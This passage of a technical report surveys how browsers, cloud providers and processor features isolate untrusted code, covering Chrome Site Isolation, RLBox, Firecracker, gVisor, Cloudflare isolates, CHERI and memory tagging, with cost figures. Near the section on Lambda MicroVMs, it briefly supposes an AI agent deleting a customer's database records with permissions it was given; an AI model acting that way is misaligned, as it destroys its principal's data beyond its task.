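Google didn't extend the full design to Android, mainly because phones have less memory. Android also discards background pages to free memory, which leaves fewer open pages that could share a process. From version 77, Chrome isolated only the sites where users entered passwords, and only on phones with at least 2 GB of memory. This increased memory use by about 3% to 5%. The Chromium Blog reported that 99% of eligible users got the feature, and that Google left it off for the other 1% to monitor and improve performance.

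In 2021 Google extended site isolation in Chrome on Android to sites where people log in through another company's account. According to Google's *Advancing Protection in Chrome on Android* (2025), Chrome also isolates a site after the user submits a form there. On phones with at least 4 GB of memory, it isolates every site if the owner has turned on Advanced Protection, a mode for people at high risk, such as journalists. Other users can turn on full isolation in an experimental settings page, though few probably know about it.

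Chromium's *Site Isolation* lists further gaps. Phones with less than 2 GB of memory get no isolation, nor does WebView, which Android apps use to display web pages. Only desktop Chrome can detect a misbehaving renderer and shut it down, so even an isolated site has less protection on a phone against an attacker who controls another renderer.

Partial isolation is a sensible use of scarce memory, because a site where the user has an account usually has more worth stealing. The decision also depended heavily on overhead. Phones and desktop computers faced the same threat, but Google accepted about 10% more memory use on desktops and only about half that increase on phones.

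### Firefox and Safari

Mozilla began isolating sites in desktop Firefox in 2021. It added the same protection to Firefox for Android in January 2026 (Firefox, 2026), more than seven years after Chrome had it on desktop.

Safari is further behind. Its engine, WebKit, has run pages in sandboxed processes for years, but it loads frames from different sites into the same process. WebKit's *Site Isolation* describes a plan with three steps: move each site's frames into their own process, repair the features this breaks, and then recover the lost speed. In January 2025 the developers were still working on the repairs. Isolation evidently still wasn't the default in June 2026, when they added a test setting to simulate having it on by default (Jenner (2026), in *[Site Isolation] Update all bots to use `--site-isolation-enabled-by-default`*).

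This delay also affects people who use other browsers on iPhones. In most countries Apple requires every iPhone browser to use WebKit, so Chrome on an iPhone doesn't have Google's version of Site Isolation.

### RLBox and software fault isolation

Site Isolation still leaves all the code that handles one site in a single renderer process. This includes libraries for fonts, spelling and media files, often written in C, where memory errors are common. If a malicious font exploits a bug in the font library, the attacker controls the whole renderer.

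Giving every library its own process would take a lot of computing resources. The median user has 6.2 renderers, so with five libraries in each, the browser would need another 31 processes. Firefox instead uses RLBox, a tool that researchers at several American universities developed with Mozilla. RLBox can confine a library inside the renderer through software fault isolation, in which a compiler changes the library's code so that it can access only its own region of memory.

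Mozilla first compiles the library to WebAssembly and then translates the result into ordinary machine code. An address in this form of WebAssembly has 32 bits, so it can refer to at most 4 GB. The translated code calculates every real address like this:

```
real address = start of the library's region + 32-bit address
```

If Firefox leaves enough unused address space after the region, the library can't reach the rest of the renderer's memory, whatever address it calculates.

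The renderer must also check what the library returns. A compromised font library might report that a font has 4 billion letters and cause an error in the code that uses the number. RLBox marks all such values as "tainted", and Firefox won't compile until a programmer has written code to check them. This guards against the unchecked data behind many of the bypasses that Lefeuvre and colleagues list, although a programmer can still write a poor check.

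Software fault isolation makes crossings fast but slows the code inside the boundary, whereas a separate process does the reverse. Suppose that confinement makes a library run 20% slower, and that a call to another process and back takes 10 microseconds for the two switches. If each call does *w* microseconds of work and crossings inside the process take almost no time, software fault isolation is cheaper when:

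```
0.2 × w < 10,   which means   w < 50 microseconds
```

A font library that handles many short pieces of text may well be below that limit. Decoding a video frame usually takes milliseconds, so it is better suited to a separate process.

Mozilla first used RLBox for a font library in 2020, and by early 2022 Firefox confined five libraries on all its platforms. Adapting each library takes time because programmers have to change every place where the browser calls it. RLBox's boundary depends on the compiler being correct, and some Spectre variants may still read beyond it because the library shares a process with everything else in the renderer. RLBox is therefore a good second barrier inside a site's process but can't replace the process boundary between sites.

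### Why the boundaries lasted

Chrome's original sandbox has been on by default since 2008, and Site Isolation has been on by default on desktop since 2018. Google published Site Isolation's memory overhead and still had available a design that used less memory, part of which it continued to use on Android. Site Isolation has lasted by this report's standard, and Google has strengthened it, for example by starting to isolate Chrome extensions from one another in 2021.

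One reason is that the danger is easy to see. Chromium's developers counted between 5 and 15 potentially exploitable renderer bugs in each of five consecutive releases in 2018 and 2019, despite years of work to prevent them. The count measures bugs, not break-ins, but it gave Google much better evidence of its risk than most companies have.

The defaults matter just as much. Google sets them for everyone, and Site Isolation uses extra memory and causes small delays that are hard to notice. Desktop users can turn it off through an experimental setting marked "not recommended", but they have little reason to look for it. Its developers also kept it from interfering with ordinary browsing. They received around 20 bug reports in the first months, and none was serious enough to make them switch it off.

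Google chose differently with Chrome's JavaScript compilers, where the loss of speed would be more obvious. The compilers make pages faster but contain many of the bugs that attackers use. Google estimates that turning off the more advanced ones would have mitigated about half of the patched bugs in its JavaScript engine that were known to have been exploited. It leaves them on by default because without them some sites would run noticeably slower and Chrome would lose its lead in speed tests. Only Advanced Protection turns them off automatically.

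Sandboxes and Site Isolation don't stop every attack. Researchers have found ways to trick Chrome into putting two sites in one process. Site Isolation also doesn't protect images or media, which an attacker could steal using 14 of the bugs Reis and colleagues reviewed. An attacker can escape the sandbox by combining a renderer bug with a second bug in the privileged process or the operating system. Needing a second bug makes the attack harder, but well-funded attackers have repeatedly managed it.

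Few organizations can afford to build such boundaries themselves. Microsoft gave up its own browser engine and has based Edge on Chromium since 2020, so it gets Site Isolation from a project that Google largely pays for. Smaller companies such as Brave and Vivaldi also build on Chromium. Sharing the code spreads the protection widely at little extra cost, but Google's decisions about how much memory isolation may use then affect the users of many other browsers.

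## Virtual machines and sandboxed kernels in shared clouds

Cloud providers, like browser makers, have to guard against strangers' code, but they run it on their own servers and charge for doing so. Since 2014 Amazon Web Services (AWS) has sold a service called Lambda, which lets customers upload small programs, or functions, and runs each one whenever a request for it arrives. A function may need only 128 MB of memory and a large server has about 1 TB, so thousands of functions can fit on one machine. Their owners don't know one another, and any of them could be an attacker.

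### Why strangers share a server

If AWS gave each customer separate hardware, most of it would sit idle. Suppose a function needs one processor core 10% of the time, at unpredictable moments. On separate hardware, it needs a whole core, which is idle 90% of the time. If a hundred unrelated functions like this share hardware, they use 10 cores on average, and 23 are enough 99.99% of the time. Eight thousand use 800 cores on average, and about 900 are enough 99.99% of the time, which leaves about 11% of the hardware idle on average.

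In *Firecracker*, Agache, Brooker and colleagues (2020) describe the system they built for AWS Lambda and call this kind of sharing a statistical bet. Sharing narrows the gap between peak and average demand only if the functions are unrelated. Functions from the same customer, and to some extent the same industry, tend to get busy together. AWS therefore saves the most by mixing unrelated customers, who also have the least reason to trust one another. On some servers, AWS promises functions up to ten times the resources the server has.

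The boundary between customers makes this sharing possible. It uses some memory and processor time, but without it AWS would need far more servers or have to ask customers to accept a risk many would refuse. Like the partitions in aircraft computers, the boundary saves money even if nothing ever goes wrong.

### What the untrusted code can reach

Providers have four main ways to separate programs on a shared server, and they differ in what a hostile program can attack.

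| Design | What the customer's code uses directly | What an attacker has to defeat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Container | The server's own kernel | That kernel or the container's setup |
| gVisor | A substitute kernel that runs as an ordinary program | The substitute kernel, then the restrictions around it |
| MicroVM | A separate Linux kernel for each virtual machine | The hypervisor, or the program that manages the virtual machine and then its sandbox |
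| Language isolate | A language engine that many customers share | The engine, then any extra defenses around it |

All the containers on a server share one Linux kernel, and their programs make requests to it through system calls. Linux has more than 300 of these calls, and a bug in any of them may let an attacker take over the whole server. An operator can block some calls, but Agache and colleagues cite a finding that a typical Ubuntu installation needs 224 of them. Stricter filters are safer but break more customers' programs.

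The software that sets up containers can also fail. In November 2025 the maintainers of runc, which starts most containers, disclosed three flaws that could let a malicious container escape to the server.

Google's gVisor puts a program called the Sentry between the customer's code and the server's kernel. Young, Zhu and colleagues (2019) report in *The True Cost of Containing* that the Sentry offered programs 211 Linux system calls but used only 55 of the server kernel's calls to provide them. Those 55 didn't include the usual calls for opening files and network connections, which attackers often exploit. A separate helper process opened files for the Sentry. An attacker who took over the Sentry would control only a heavily restricted process.

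A microVM is a small virtual machine with very few simulated devices. The provider assumes that an attacker may take over the Linux kernel inside it, and relies on a hypervisor and the processor's virtualization support to isolate that kernel from the rest of the server. The customer's code can therefore use every feature of the kernel, and the provider no longer has to choose between blocking system calls and running ordinary programs.

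A language isolate is a private area of memory that a language engine maintains for one program. Cloudflare uses isolates in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, to run many customers' programs in one process. As with Erlang, the boundary between programs depends on the language's own software rather than on the kernel.

### How Lambda moved to Firecracker

In Lambda's first design, AWS ran each function in a container and ran each customer's containers in virtual machines that no other customer used. According to Amazon Science's *How AWS's Firecracker virtual machines work* (2020), AWS chose virtual machines because containers didn't separate customers strongly enough.

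This was safe but inefficient. The virtual machines had fixed sizes, so a customer with three 128 MB functions in a 2 GB machine would leave about 1.6 GB that nobody else could use. Typical virtual machines also took seconds to start, and AWS still had to trade security against compatibility in the containers inside them.

AWS wanted to give every Lambda function its own virtual machine, but the usual software for managing one was too large. QEMU, the standard program for simulating a virtual machine's devices on Linux, has more than 1.4 million lines of code and supports more than 40 devices, including USB, video and sound. Firecracker replaces it with about 50,000 lines in Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. It can't run Windows and simulates little more than a disk, a network card and a serial port, which was enough for Lambda functions.

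Firecracker also runs in its own sandbox, which permits only 24 system calls and a short list of device commands. An attacker who escapes from a virtual machine into Firecracker must still break out of this sandbox.

The trusted computing base is much larger than 50,000 lines, however, because Firecracker depends on KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, and on the server's Linux kernel. KVM adds about 120,000 lines, and the kernel handles tasks such as scheduling and disk access. The engineers accepted this because those parts were well tested and AWS staff already knew how to operate them.

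AWS began moving Lambda to Firecracker in 2018, starting with internal users. It already replaced each function's environment at least every 12 hours, so it could start the replacement in a microVM. When some customers reported slow DNS lookups, AWS moved them back to the old system until it found a configuration error.

Customers didn't have to divide or rewrite their programs, because the boundary surrounds a whole function. This avoids the skilled work that, according to Lefeuvre and colleagues, makes boundaries inside programs rare. AWS also turned off hyper-threading, which lets two programs share a core at the same time, on the new servers. It gave up some processing capacity to make attacks such as Spectre harder.

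### Eight thousand functions on one server

AWS wanted isolation to add no more than about 10% to each function's use of memory and processor time. According to Agache and colleagues, Firecracker adds less than 5 MB of memory per virtual machine, starts application code in less than 125 milliseconds, and can create up to 150 virtual machines a second on one server.

Memory overhead is especially important when functions are small. A server with 1 TB of memory holds 8,000 functions of 128 MB each. If each function needs another 5 MB, the overhead totals 40 GB, or about 4% of the server's memory. Agache and colleagues also measured the overhead of Firecracker, QEMU and Intel's Cloud Hypervisor, which shares much of its code with Firecracker. The rest of the table is based on those measurements.

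| Software | Overhead per virtual machine | Overhead for 8,000 | Share of the functions' memory | Functions that fit in 1 TB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Firecracker, stated limit | 5 MB | 40 GB | 4% | 7,700 |
| Firecracker, measured | 3 MB | 24 GB | 2% | 7,800 |
| Cloud Hypervisor, measured | 13 MB | 104 GB | 10% | 7,300 |
| QEMU, measured | 131 MB | 1,048 GB | 102% | 3,950 |

QEMU's overhead would take more memory than the functions themselves, so AWS would need about twice as many servers. QEMU would meet the 10% target only for functions with at least 1.3 GB of memory. These figures don't include the memory used by each virtual machine's kernel, which comes out of the customer's allotment.

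Fast starts save memory too. Lambda keeps a few virtual machines ready so that customers don't wait for one to start, and the average number it needs is:

```
spare machines = new machines per second × seconds to create one
```

At eight new machines a second and 0.125 seconds each, one spare is enough. If each took 3 seconds, Lambda would need 24.

Firecracker was slower than QEMU at some other tasks. In the 2020 tests, a Firecracker virtual machine could make about 13,000 small disk reads a second on hardware capable of more than 340,000, and its network connection ran at about a third of the server's own speed. The engineers expected to improve both speeds but judged them adequate for Lambda. The same speeds might be inadequate for a large database.

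### What gVisor slows down

gVisor doesn't need virtualization hardware, so it can run on servers where a microVM can't. Its overhead depends much more on what the program does. Young and colleagues measured these slowdowns in 2019, mostly against ordinary containers:

| Operation | Slowdown |
| --- | --- |
| Simple system call | 2.2 times |
| Memory allocation | 2.5 times |
| Large download | 2.8 times |
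| Opening and closing a file stored inside the Sentry | 12 times |
| Opening and closing a file outside it | 216 times |

The last figure means about 0.5 milliseconds instead of 0.002, so a program that opens ten files and then calculates for a minute would hardly be affected. Loading Python libraries, which involves many small files, usually took two to four times as long. Keeping the libraries inside the Sentry removed much of that delay.

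Google has since made gVisor faster. *Releasing Systrap* (Bogomolov, 2023) introduced a quicker way to intercept system calls. Edera, a competitor, notes that the Sentry now opens outside files more directly, so the 216-fold slowdown figure is out of date.

The time spent intercepting calls can still matter. An intercepted call took about 800 nanoseconds in 2021, against 70 for an ordinary system call (gVisor, 2021). At that difference, a program that makes 10,000 calls a second would lose 0.7% of its time, and one that makes 200,000 would lose about 15%. Pure calculation runs at full speed, according to gVisor's *Performance Guide*.

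Most business software seems closer to the lower figure. Engineers at the Chinese payments company Ant reported in gVisor (2021) that 70% of their applications had less than 1% overhead and another 25% had less than 3%. They had tuned gVisor for their own programs, so other companies may not do as well without similar tuning.

### Cloudflare's opposite choice

Cloudflare Workers, a competitor to Lambda, runs thousands of customers' programs on each machine without giving each program its own process or virtual machine. Cloudflare's *Mitigating Spectre and Other Security Threats* (2020) explains why. Cloudflare had servers in 200 locations and wanted every customer's program to be available in all of them, close to its users. A provider with a few huge data centers can send all of a small customer's traffic to one machine, but Cloudflare had to keep each program ready everywhere, including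 in locations with room for only a few machines. Each program could therefore use only a couple of megabytes of memory.

Many of the programs also need less than a millisecond per request, so one core may switch between thousands of customers in a second. Cloudflare found that giving each customer a separate process could easily take ten times as much processor time.

That is Cloudflare's own estimate, but it is plausible for tiny programs. Suppose a request needs 20 microseconds of work and 15 process switches at 12 microseconds each. It would take 200 microseconds in total, ten times as long as the work alone. If the request needed 10 milliseconds of work, the same switches would add less than 2%.

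Cloudflare added several defenses to make up for the weaker boundary:

- Customers can upload only JavaScript and WebAssembly. Cloudflare translates these into machine code itself, which gives it more control over what the code can do.
- The clock stands still while a program calculates, and programs can't run several threads at once. Both restrictions make it harder to measure the small delays that Spectre depends on.
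- Customers on the free plan don't share a process with large corporate customers.
- A second sandbox blocks the whole process from files and the network. Other processes on the machine check and carry out its requests.
- Cloudflare installs fixes for V8 within 24 hours. In 2020, Chrome took about 15 days.

In 2021 Cloudflare also began moving programs that behaved suspiciously into their own processes. Corry and Gupta's *Safe in the sandbox* describes two later additions. One uses a processor feature to protect customers' memory from one another. The other is a sandbox inside V8 that, much like RLBox, limits the addresses a program can calculate.

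These defenses have not always been enough. *A revisit of remote Spectre attacks on Cloudflare Workers* (Schwarzl and Pedersen, August 2026) reports that Cloudflare's researchers used one of their own programs on the live service to read a secret they had planted in another. Cloudflare has since blocked the attack and found no sign that anyone else had used it.

Google faced the same problem in Chrome and moved sites into separate processes. Malte Ubl of Vercel, which competes with Cloudflare and once ran its own service on it, cites this as a sign that V8's boundary isn't sufficient. He concedes that Cloudflare can update its servers much faster than users update their browsers. That helps with known bugs in V8, but not with flaws that attackers find first.

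Cloudflare had a strong commercial reason to keep customers apart but still chose a boundary weaker than a process. Corry and Gupta explain that it runs Workers as efficiently as possible to keep prices low and offer a generous free tier. The service can't make money if customers who pay nothing use much memory. Most customers also can't practically test how well a provider separates them, so they are more likely to notice a lower price than a stronger boundary. Sharing servers gives providers a good reason for some isolation, but competition also affects how strong it is.

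But isolates can't run every program. Nomitch and Villalonga Simón (2025) announced in *Simple, scalable, and global* that Cloudflare would also offer containers, partly so that customers could run code in any language.

### Looser and tighter isolation at AWS

In November 2025 AWS introduced two options that changed Lambda's isolation in opposite directions. One of them, Lambda Managed Instances, uses containers instead of Firecracker. The containers run on virtual machines in the customer's account, and one environment can handle several requests at once. AWS's *Lambda Managed Instances* recommends the option for heavy, predictable traffic. Customers pay the normal rental price of the machines, less any discounts, plus a 15% management fee.

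AWS's *Security and permissions* warns customers not to rely on containers for security. Functions in the same group of machines must be mutually trusted, so customers must create another group for any functions they need to separate.

This is close to Lambda's original design, which used containers to separate one customer's functions and virtual machines to separate customers. The cheaper option removes a strong boundary only between functions of the same customer, so an attacker who escapes from a container will probably reach another of that customer's functions. The customer who chose the option gets the savings and bears most of the risk, though the people whose data it holds may also be harmed.

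The tighter option, tenant isolation mode, is for companies with many clients of their own. Suppose a payroll company uses one Lambda function for all its clients. Lambda normally reuses the function's environment, so data from one client's request may still be in memory when the next client's request arrives. The company could write code to clear the data, but AWS calls such approaches bug-prone. It could create a separate function for every client, but that might mean maintaining thousands of copies.

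With tenant isolation, Lambda never reuses one client's environment for another. AWS's *Tenant isolation* lists disadvantages including an extra charge for each new environment and more startup delays. The option is off by default. Customers can turn it on only when they create a function, and they must create a new function to turn it off.

The payroll company pays for this boundary, but its clients' employees suffer if their salaries leak. Those employees can't turn the option on and probably don't know it exists. AWS isolates its customers from one another by default but leaves this decision to the payroll company, which may bear only part of the loss.

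### A virtual machine for each agent session

In June 2026 AWS began selling Firecracker's isolation more directly, through Lambda MicroVMs. The service gives each user or session a separate virtual machine for running code that the application's developer didn't write. AWS's *Run isolated sandboxes with full lifecycle control* lists AI coding assistants among the intended uses. Lambda prepares a virtual machine once and saves a copy of its memory and disk, so new sessions start from that copy instead of booting an operating system. A session can run for up to eight hours and pause when idle. By August, the service was available in ten regions, according to AWS (2026).

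*What you need to know about Lambda MicroVMs* (2026) reports that AgentCore Runtime, AWS's service for hosting AI agents, relies on the same Firecracker boundary but gives customers less control inside the virtual machine.

Other providers have made different choices for code that agents write. InfoQ's *AWS Launches Lambda MicroVMs for Isolated Agent and User Code Execution* (2026) lists small virtual machines at Microsoft, gVisor at Google, and containers at Cloudflare, which keeps isolates for lighter work. Agents often need to install software and run ordinary Linux programs, which isolates can't support.

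It is hard to tell how much extra customers pay for isolation. InfoQ quotes a Reddit user who calculated that the smallest setup, with one core and 2 GB of memory, costs $3.03 a day, more than nine times the "spot" price of Fargate, AWS's container service. InfoQ attributes the difference to isolation and the ability to pause, but isolation explains little of it. Fargate also uses Firecracker, and spot capacity is cheap because AWS can take it back at short notice.

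The virtual machine protects AWS and its other customers from whatever the agent runs, but it doesn't stop the agent from misusing permissions its own customer has given it. If the agent has the password to the customer's database, it can delete the records from inside the virtual machine.

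## Processor features that make isolation cheaper

The boundaries around browser processes and virtual machines depend on the memory management unit (MMU), the part of a processor that controls which memory a program can reach. Crossing one often takes thousands of cycles, which discourages programmers from dividing software into small parts. Since the 1980s, chip designers have offered several mechanisms that make crossings faster or divide memory more finely. If overhead is the main reason boundaries erode, these mechanisms should have made boundaries more common and helped them last longer.

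### How a processor keeps processes apart

The MMU divides memory into pages, usually of 4 KB. The kernel gives each process a page table, which lists where each of its pages is in physical memory and what the process may do with it. Suppose two processes both read from page 5. The first process's table maps page 5 to physical page 900, and the second's maps it to physical page 317. If the first table has no entry for physical page 317, the first process has no address for it.

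Only the kernel can change the register that holds the location of the current page table. Because consulting the table at every access would be slow, the processor keeps recent results in a small cache called the TLB. To switch processes, the processor enters the kernel, the kernel sets the register to the location of the new process's page table, and the processor returns to user code. The old TLB entries no longer apply, so a simple processor discards them all, and the new process has to refill the TLB as it runs.

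Behrens (2022), in *Understanding and Improving the Performance of Mitigating Transient Execution Attacks*, measured the individual instructions. On an Intel server processor from 2014, entering the kernel took 49 cycles, changing the page table took 206 and leaving the kernel took 40. The total, 295 cycles, is less than a tenth of the 3,400 that *Measuring Software Performance on Linux* gives as the minimum for a full switch. The machines differ, but most of the switch time goes to other work, such as saving state and refilling caches.

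Address-space tags reduce how much of the TLB must be refilled after a process switch. The processor labels each TLB entry with a number for the process it belongs to and ignores entries with other numbers, so it doesn't have to clear the TLB at each switch. Linux has used these tags on x86 processors since version 4.14, released in 2017. The tags don't reduce refilling of the data caches. *The Computer System Trail* (2026) describes a partial remedy for that, assigning processes to particular cores so that switches happen less often.

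### Meltdown made kernel calls slower

Until 2018, an ordinary call to the kernel didn't need to switch page tables. Operating systems kept the kernel's memory in every process's table and marked it as off limits to user code. The Meltdown attack showed that Intel processors, and some from IBM and Arm, could read this memory before they enforced the restriction. An attacker could then recover the data by timing the cache, as in Spectre.

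The fix gives each process a second page table for use outside the kernel. This table includes only as much of the kernel as is needed to enter and leave it. According to *Page Table Isolation (PTI)* in the Linux kernel documentation, the memory overhead is only 4 KB per process and about 2 MB for the whole system. But the processor must switch page tables on every entry to and exit from the kernel. Without address-space tags, each switch would also empty the TLB.

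Researchers soon found related attacks that read data left in the processor's internal buffers, so some processors must also clear those buffers before leaving the kernel. The totals below add up Behrens's measurements, in cycles, for one call to the kernel and back.

| Processor | Enter and leave | Two page-table changes | Clear buffers | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intel Broadwell (2014) | 89 | 412 | 610 | 1,111 |
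| Intel Skylake (2015) | 84 | 382 | 518 | 984 |
| Intel Cascade Lake (2019) | 113 | Not needed | 458 | 571 |
| AMD Zen 3 (2020) | 138 | Not needed | Not needed | 138 |
| Intel Ice Lake Server (2021) | 77 | Not needed | Not needed | 77 |

Intel had promised that changes to its chips would make the Meltdown fix unnecessary. *Fallout* (2019) tested whether kernel data was safe on the first such processors and found another way to read what the kernel had recently written. Clearing the processor's buffers took longer on Cascade Lake than two page-table changes had taken on Broadwell.

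The effect on whole programs depended on how often they called the kernel. Behrens reports that the Meltdown fix alone caused a slowdown of about 10% in a set of tests that mostly call the kernel. *This is How You Lose the Transient Execution War* (2023) cites a measured slowdown of 30%, which an alternative fix using virtual-machine hardware reduced to 13%. *Measuring the Impact of Spectre and Meltdown* (2018) recorded slowdowns, with the Spectre fixes included, of about 15% for network connections and 50% for files on a local disk. *A Systematic Evaluation of Transient Execution Attacks and Defenses* (2018) reports slowdowns of 7% to 16% on Intel and 3% to 4% on AMD for a broader set of tests.

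All major operating systems adopted the Meltdown fix despite these slowdowns. Linux turns it on by default, though administrators can turn it off with one setting at startup. This is good evidence that the boundary around the kernel is worth keeping even when crossing it is slow, since without the boundary any program could read other programs' passwords.

Developers gave speed more weight where the threat seemed smaller. One defense Behrens tested, against the Speculative Store Bypass attack, slowed a calculation by up to 34%. The attack was hard to carry out, and Linux's developers left the defense off for most programs. For a time they turned it on automatically for programs, including Firefox, that used a common sandboxing feature, but they stopped in version 5.16, released in January 2022.

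### Protection keys

Protection keys let a program divide its own memory without switching page tables. On Intel processors, each page-table entry has a 4-bit key, which allows 16 groups of pages. A separate register holds two bits for each key, one that blocks all access and one that blocks writing. A program can change this register in tens of cycles without entering the kernel.

Suppose a web server puts its session keys in pages tagged with protection key 3 and normally blocks access to those pages. A short encryption function unblocks the pages, uses a session key and blocks them again. A bug elsewhere in the server that reads the wrong memory can't read the session keys.

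However, any code in the process can change the register, so an attacker who can jump to the instruction that unblocks key 3 gets the same access as the encryption function. Developers have to find every such instruction in the program, including ones that appear by accident when the processor starts reading in the middle of another instruction, and make sure an attacker can't use them. They also have to restrict some kernel calls, because the kernel may read a protected page on the attacker's behalf.

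These checks add overhead, so Lefeuvre and colleagues call it unsound to compare the switching time of protection keys with that of mechanisms that don't need the checks. They also note that a variant of Meltdown could bypass Intel's keys completely, and that software methods for creating more than 16 groups are slow.

Cloudflare uses protection keys to help separate its customers' isolates. With thousands of customers on a machine, many have to share a key, so the keys can only supplement its other defenses.

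### CHERI

CHERI, developed by the University of Cambridge and SRI International, builds capabilities into the processor. An ordinary pointer is a 64-bit number, so a program can compute a pointer to any address. CHERI replaces the pointer with a 128-bit capability that holds the address, the bounds of the memory it can access, and permissions such as reading or writing. Two full 64-bit bounds wouldn't fit, so the processor compresses them.

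One more bit, the tag, shows whether the capability is valid. The processor keeps it where ordinary instructions can't write. If a program overwrites any part of a capability with ordinary data, the processor clears the tag and will not use the result as a pointer. Storing one tag bit for every 128 bits of memory adds about 0.8% to memory use.

Suppose a program holds a capability for the 64 bytes from address 1,000 to 1,063. It can derive a narrower capability for the first 16 bytes and pass that to an image library. If the library tries to read address 1,016, the processor stops it. The library can't widen the bounds, because a program can derive a capability only from one it already has, and the new capability can't grant more access than the original.

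A compartment is a part of a program that starts with a limited set of capabilities. Other code enters it through a pair of sealed capabilities, one for the compartment's code and one for its data. Software can't use or change a sealed capability until the processor unseals it. A special jump instruction checks that the pair belongs together, unseals both and starts running the compartment's code at the approved address. This works much like a gate in Multics, but it can protect the caller and the compartment from each other. Software still has to switch to a separate stack and clear any registers that could leak data.

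Arm built a prototype processor called Morello under a UK government program. *CAPIO* (2025) says it has four cores running at up to 2.5 GHz and can run full operating systems. *Should Your Database Systems Use Hardware-Assisted Memory Safety Extensions in Production?* (Meignan--Masson, Fink and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of several databases compiled so that every pointer became a capability. Redis, which keeps its data in memory, slowed by 5% on average. LevelDB, another data store, slowed by 53% with its data in memory and by 48% with its data on disk.

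The difference depends largely on how heavily a program uses pointers. Capabilities are twice as large as ordinary pointers, so only half as many fit in the cache. In the same tests, scanning a tree with large blocks of data took 14% longer. One queue that constantly updated shared pointers took up to 858% longer, though the slowdown fell to 149% with more threads.

To move Redis to CHERI, the researchers added only 140 lines and removed 33 in a program of 281,000 lines. They had to rewrite code that stored pointers as ordinary numbers, because the pointers would lose their tags. They couldn't move MySQL because it relies on the cryptography library OpenSSL, and no suitable version of OpenSSL existed.

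These tests measured the overhead of checking every pointer, not of moving between compartments, and a commercial processor could be better optimized than Morello. But in 2026 Meignan--Masson and colleagues still described CHERI as available only on research hardware. A version for small devices may reach the market sooner. *CHERI under Fault Injection* (2026) describes CHERIoT, a Microsoft Research design that provides compartments on chips with little memory, and SCI Semiconductor has announced products based on it. Codasip has offered a larger CHERI design for other chipmakers to license. A group at RISC-V International, which maintains an open instruction set for processors, has drafted a CHERI standard so that chips from different manufacturers could run the same software.

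### Memory tagging

Arm's Memory Tagging Extension gives each 16 bytes of memory a 4-bit tag and stores a matching tag in otherwise unused bits of pointers to that memory. When the program uses a pointer, the processor compares the two tags and reports an error if they differ. The program's memory allocator, which hands out blocks of memory, normally chooses a random tag for each new block and a different one when the program frees the block.

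With 16 equally likely tags, a stray pointer matches the memory it reaches one time in 16. The chance of catching the error and the memory needed for tags are:

```
chance of catching a random mismatch = 1 − 1/16 = 15/16 = 93.75%
memory for tags = 4 bits / (16 × 8 bits) = 1/32 = 3.1%
```

A 15 in 16 chance of detection is excellent for finding bugs. If the same bug occurs in three independent runs, the chance of missing it every time is 1 in 4,096. An allocator can also give neighboring blocks different tags, which always catches a program that runs past the end of one block into the next.

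An attacker may only need to guess a matching tag once. If each guess has an independent 1 in 16 chance, the chance of at least one match in 11 attempts is 1 − (15/16)¹¹, or 51%. Each failure may crash the program and alert somebody, but a service that restarts automatically could give the attacker many attempts. An attacker who already runs code in the process doesn't need to guess, because any code there can read and change tags. Memory tagging therefore can't protect two programs from each other, and is mainly useful for catching bugs before attackers can exploit them.

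*Preventing Kernel Hacks with HAKC*, by McKee, Giannaris and colleagues, explains that 16 tags are also too few to divide the Linux kernel usefully, because each compartment would still contain too much code. Their system reuses tags and adds a cryptographic signature to each pointer to help tell compartments apart. They used it to isolate Linux's IPv6 networking code, which has more than 55,000 lines, and web server tests ran 1.6% to 24% slower.

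The researchers also sorted 567 serious Linux vulnerabilities by what could have stopped them. They estimated that only compartments would have stopped 229, only protection against memory errors 193, and either one 71. The numbers are rough because many of the vulnerabilities were classified by keywords in their descriptions. Still, these estimates suggest that better bug detection would leave many reasons to divide the kernel.

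Memory tagging is much easier to adopt than CHERI because usually only the allocator has to change. On a commercial Arm server, Meignan--Masson and colleagues measured average slowdowns of 1% for Redis and 7% for LevelDB, and at most 6% for MySQL. Tagging barely slowed reads, but it slowed writes more because this processor had to load the old tag first, which nearly tripled cache misses in one test.

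Apple introduced Memory Integrity Enforcement with the iPhone 17 and iPhone Air in September 2025. It combines an improved form of memory tagging with allocators that keep different types of data apart. Apple turned it on by default for the kernel and more than 70 system processes, while developers of other apps have to opt in. Google's Pixel phones have supported memory tagging since the Pixel 8 in 2023, at first only as an option for developers. Android 16 included it in Advanced Protection, an optional mode, on phones with the necessary hardware. Most Android users don't turn that mode on, so they get less benefit from similar hardware.

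### Hardware that didn't last

Intel's iAPX 432, released in 1981, used capabilities long before CHERI and checked access to every object in hardware. In typical tests it ran at about a quarter the speed of Intel's 80286 at the same clock rate, and Intel abandoned it within a few years.

Many engineers took this as proof that capabilities were too slow. Robert Colwell and his colleagues later analyzed the processor and found other important causes of the slowness. The compiler used slow protected calls even within a module, where much faster calls would have been enough. It also copied data that it could have passed by reference. The processor lacked ordinary data registers and was slow to fetch data from memory. Better engineering would have removed much of the delay, although the checks on objects would still have taken some time.

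Intel's Memory Protection Extensions (MPX), introduced in 2015, let a compiler add instructions that compared each pointer with its bounds. Unlike CHERI, MPX kept most bounds in a table separate from the pointers, so the program had to do extra work to find them, and two threads could leave a pointer and its bounds mismatched. MPX often slowed programs by half or more and didn't catch the use of freed memory. The GCC compiler's developers removed support in 2019, Linux's developers did the same in 2020, and Intel left MPX out of later processors.

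Intel's Software Guard Extensions, or SGX, created enclaves, regions of memory that even the kernel isn't supposed to read. One consumer use, which mostly benefited film studios, was to stop PC owners from copying films on Ultra HD Blu-ray discs. Researchers repeatedly broke into enclaves, including with the Foreshadow attack in 2018. Intel dropped SGX from consumer chips starting with its 11th-generation Core processors, and official playback of those discs stopped working on newer PCs. Intel kept SGX on server processors, where customers want to protect their data from the cloud provider that runs the machine.

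SGX's overhead can't easily explain this difference, since the mechanism was much the same on both kinds of chip. Unlike most PC owners, cloud customers had a reason to pay for the boundary.

### Cheaper crossings and the work of redesign

Lefeuvre and colleagues studied 61 divided programs, and all but two rely on page tables. The exceptions are Google's V8, which uses software fault isolation, and Firefox's library sandboxing, which can use several mechanisms but ships with software fault isolation. None of the 61 depends on the newer processor features.

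New processor features take years to reach most users, and they differ between manufacturers. A program designed around protection keys needs a second design for computers without them, or users of those computers go unprotected. Software fault isolation spread faster because it runs on existing machines.

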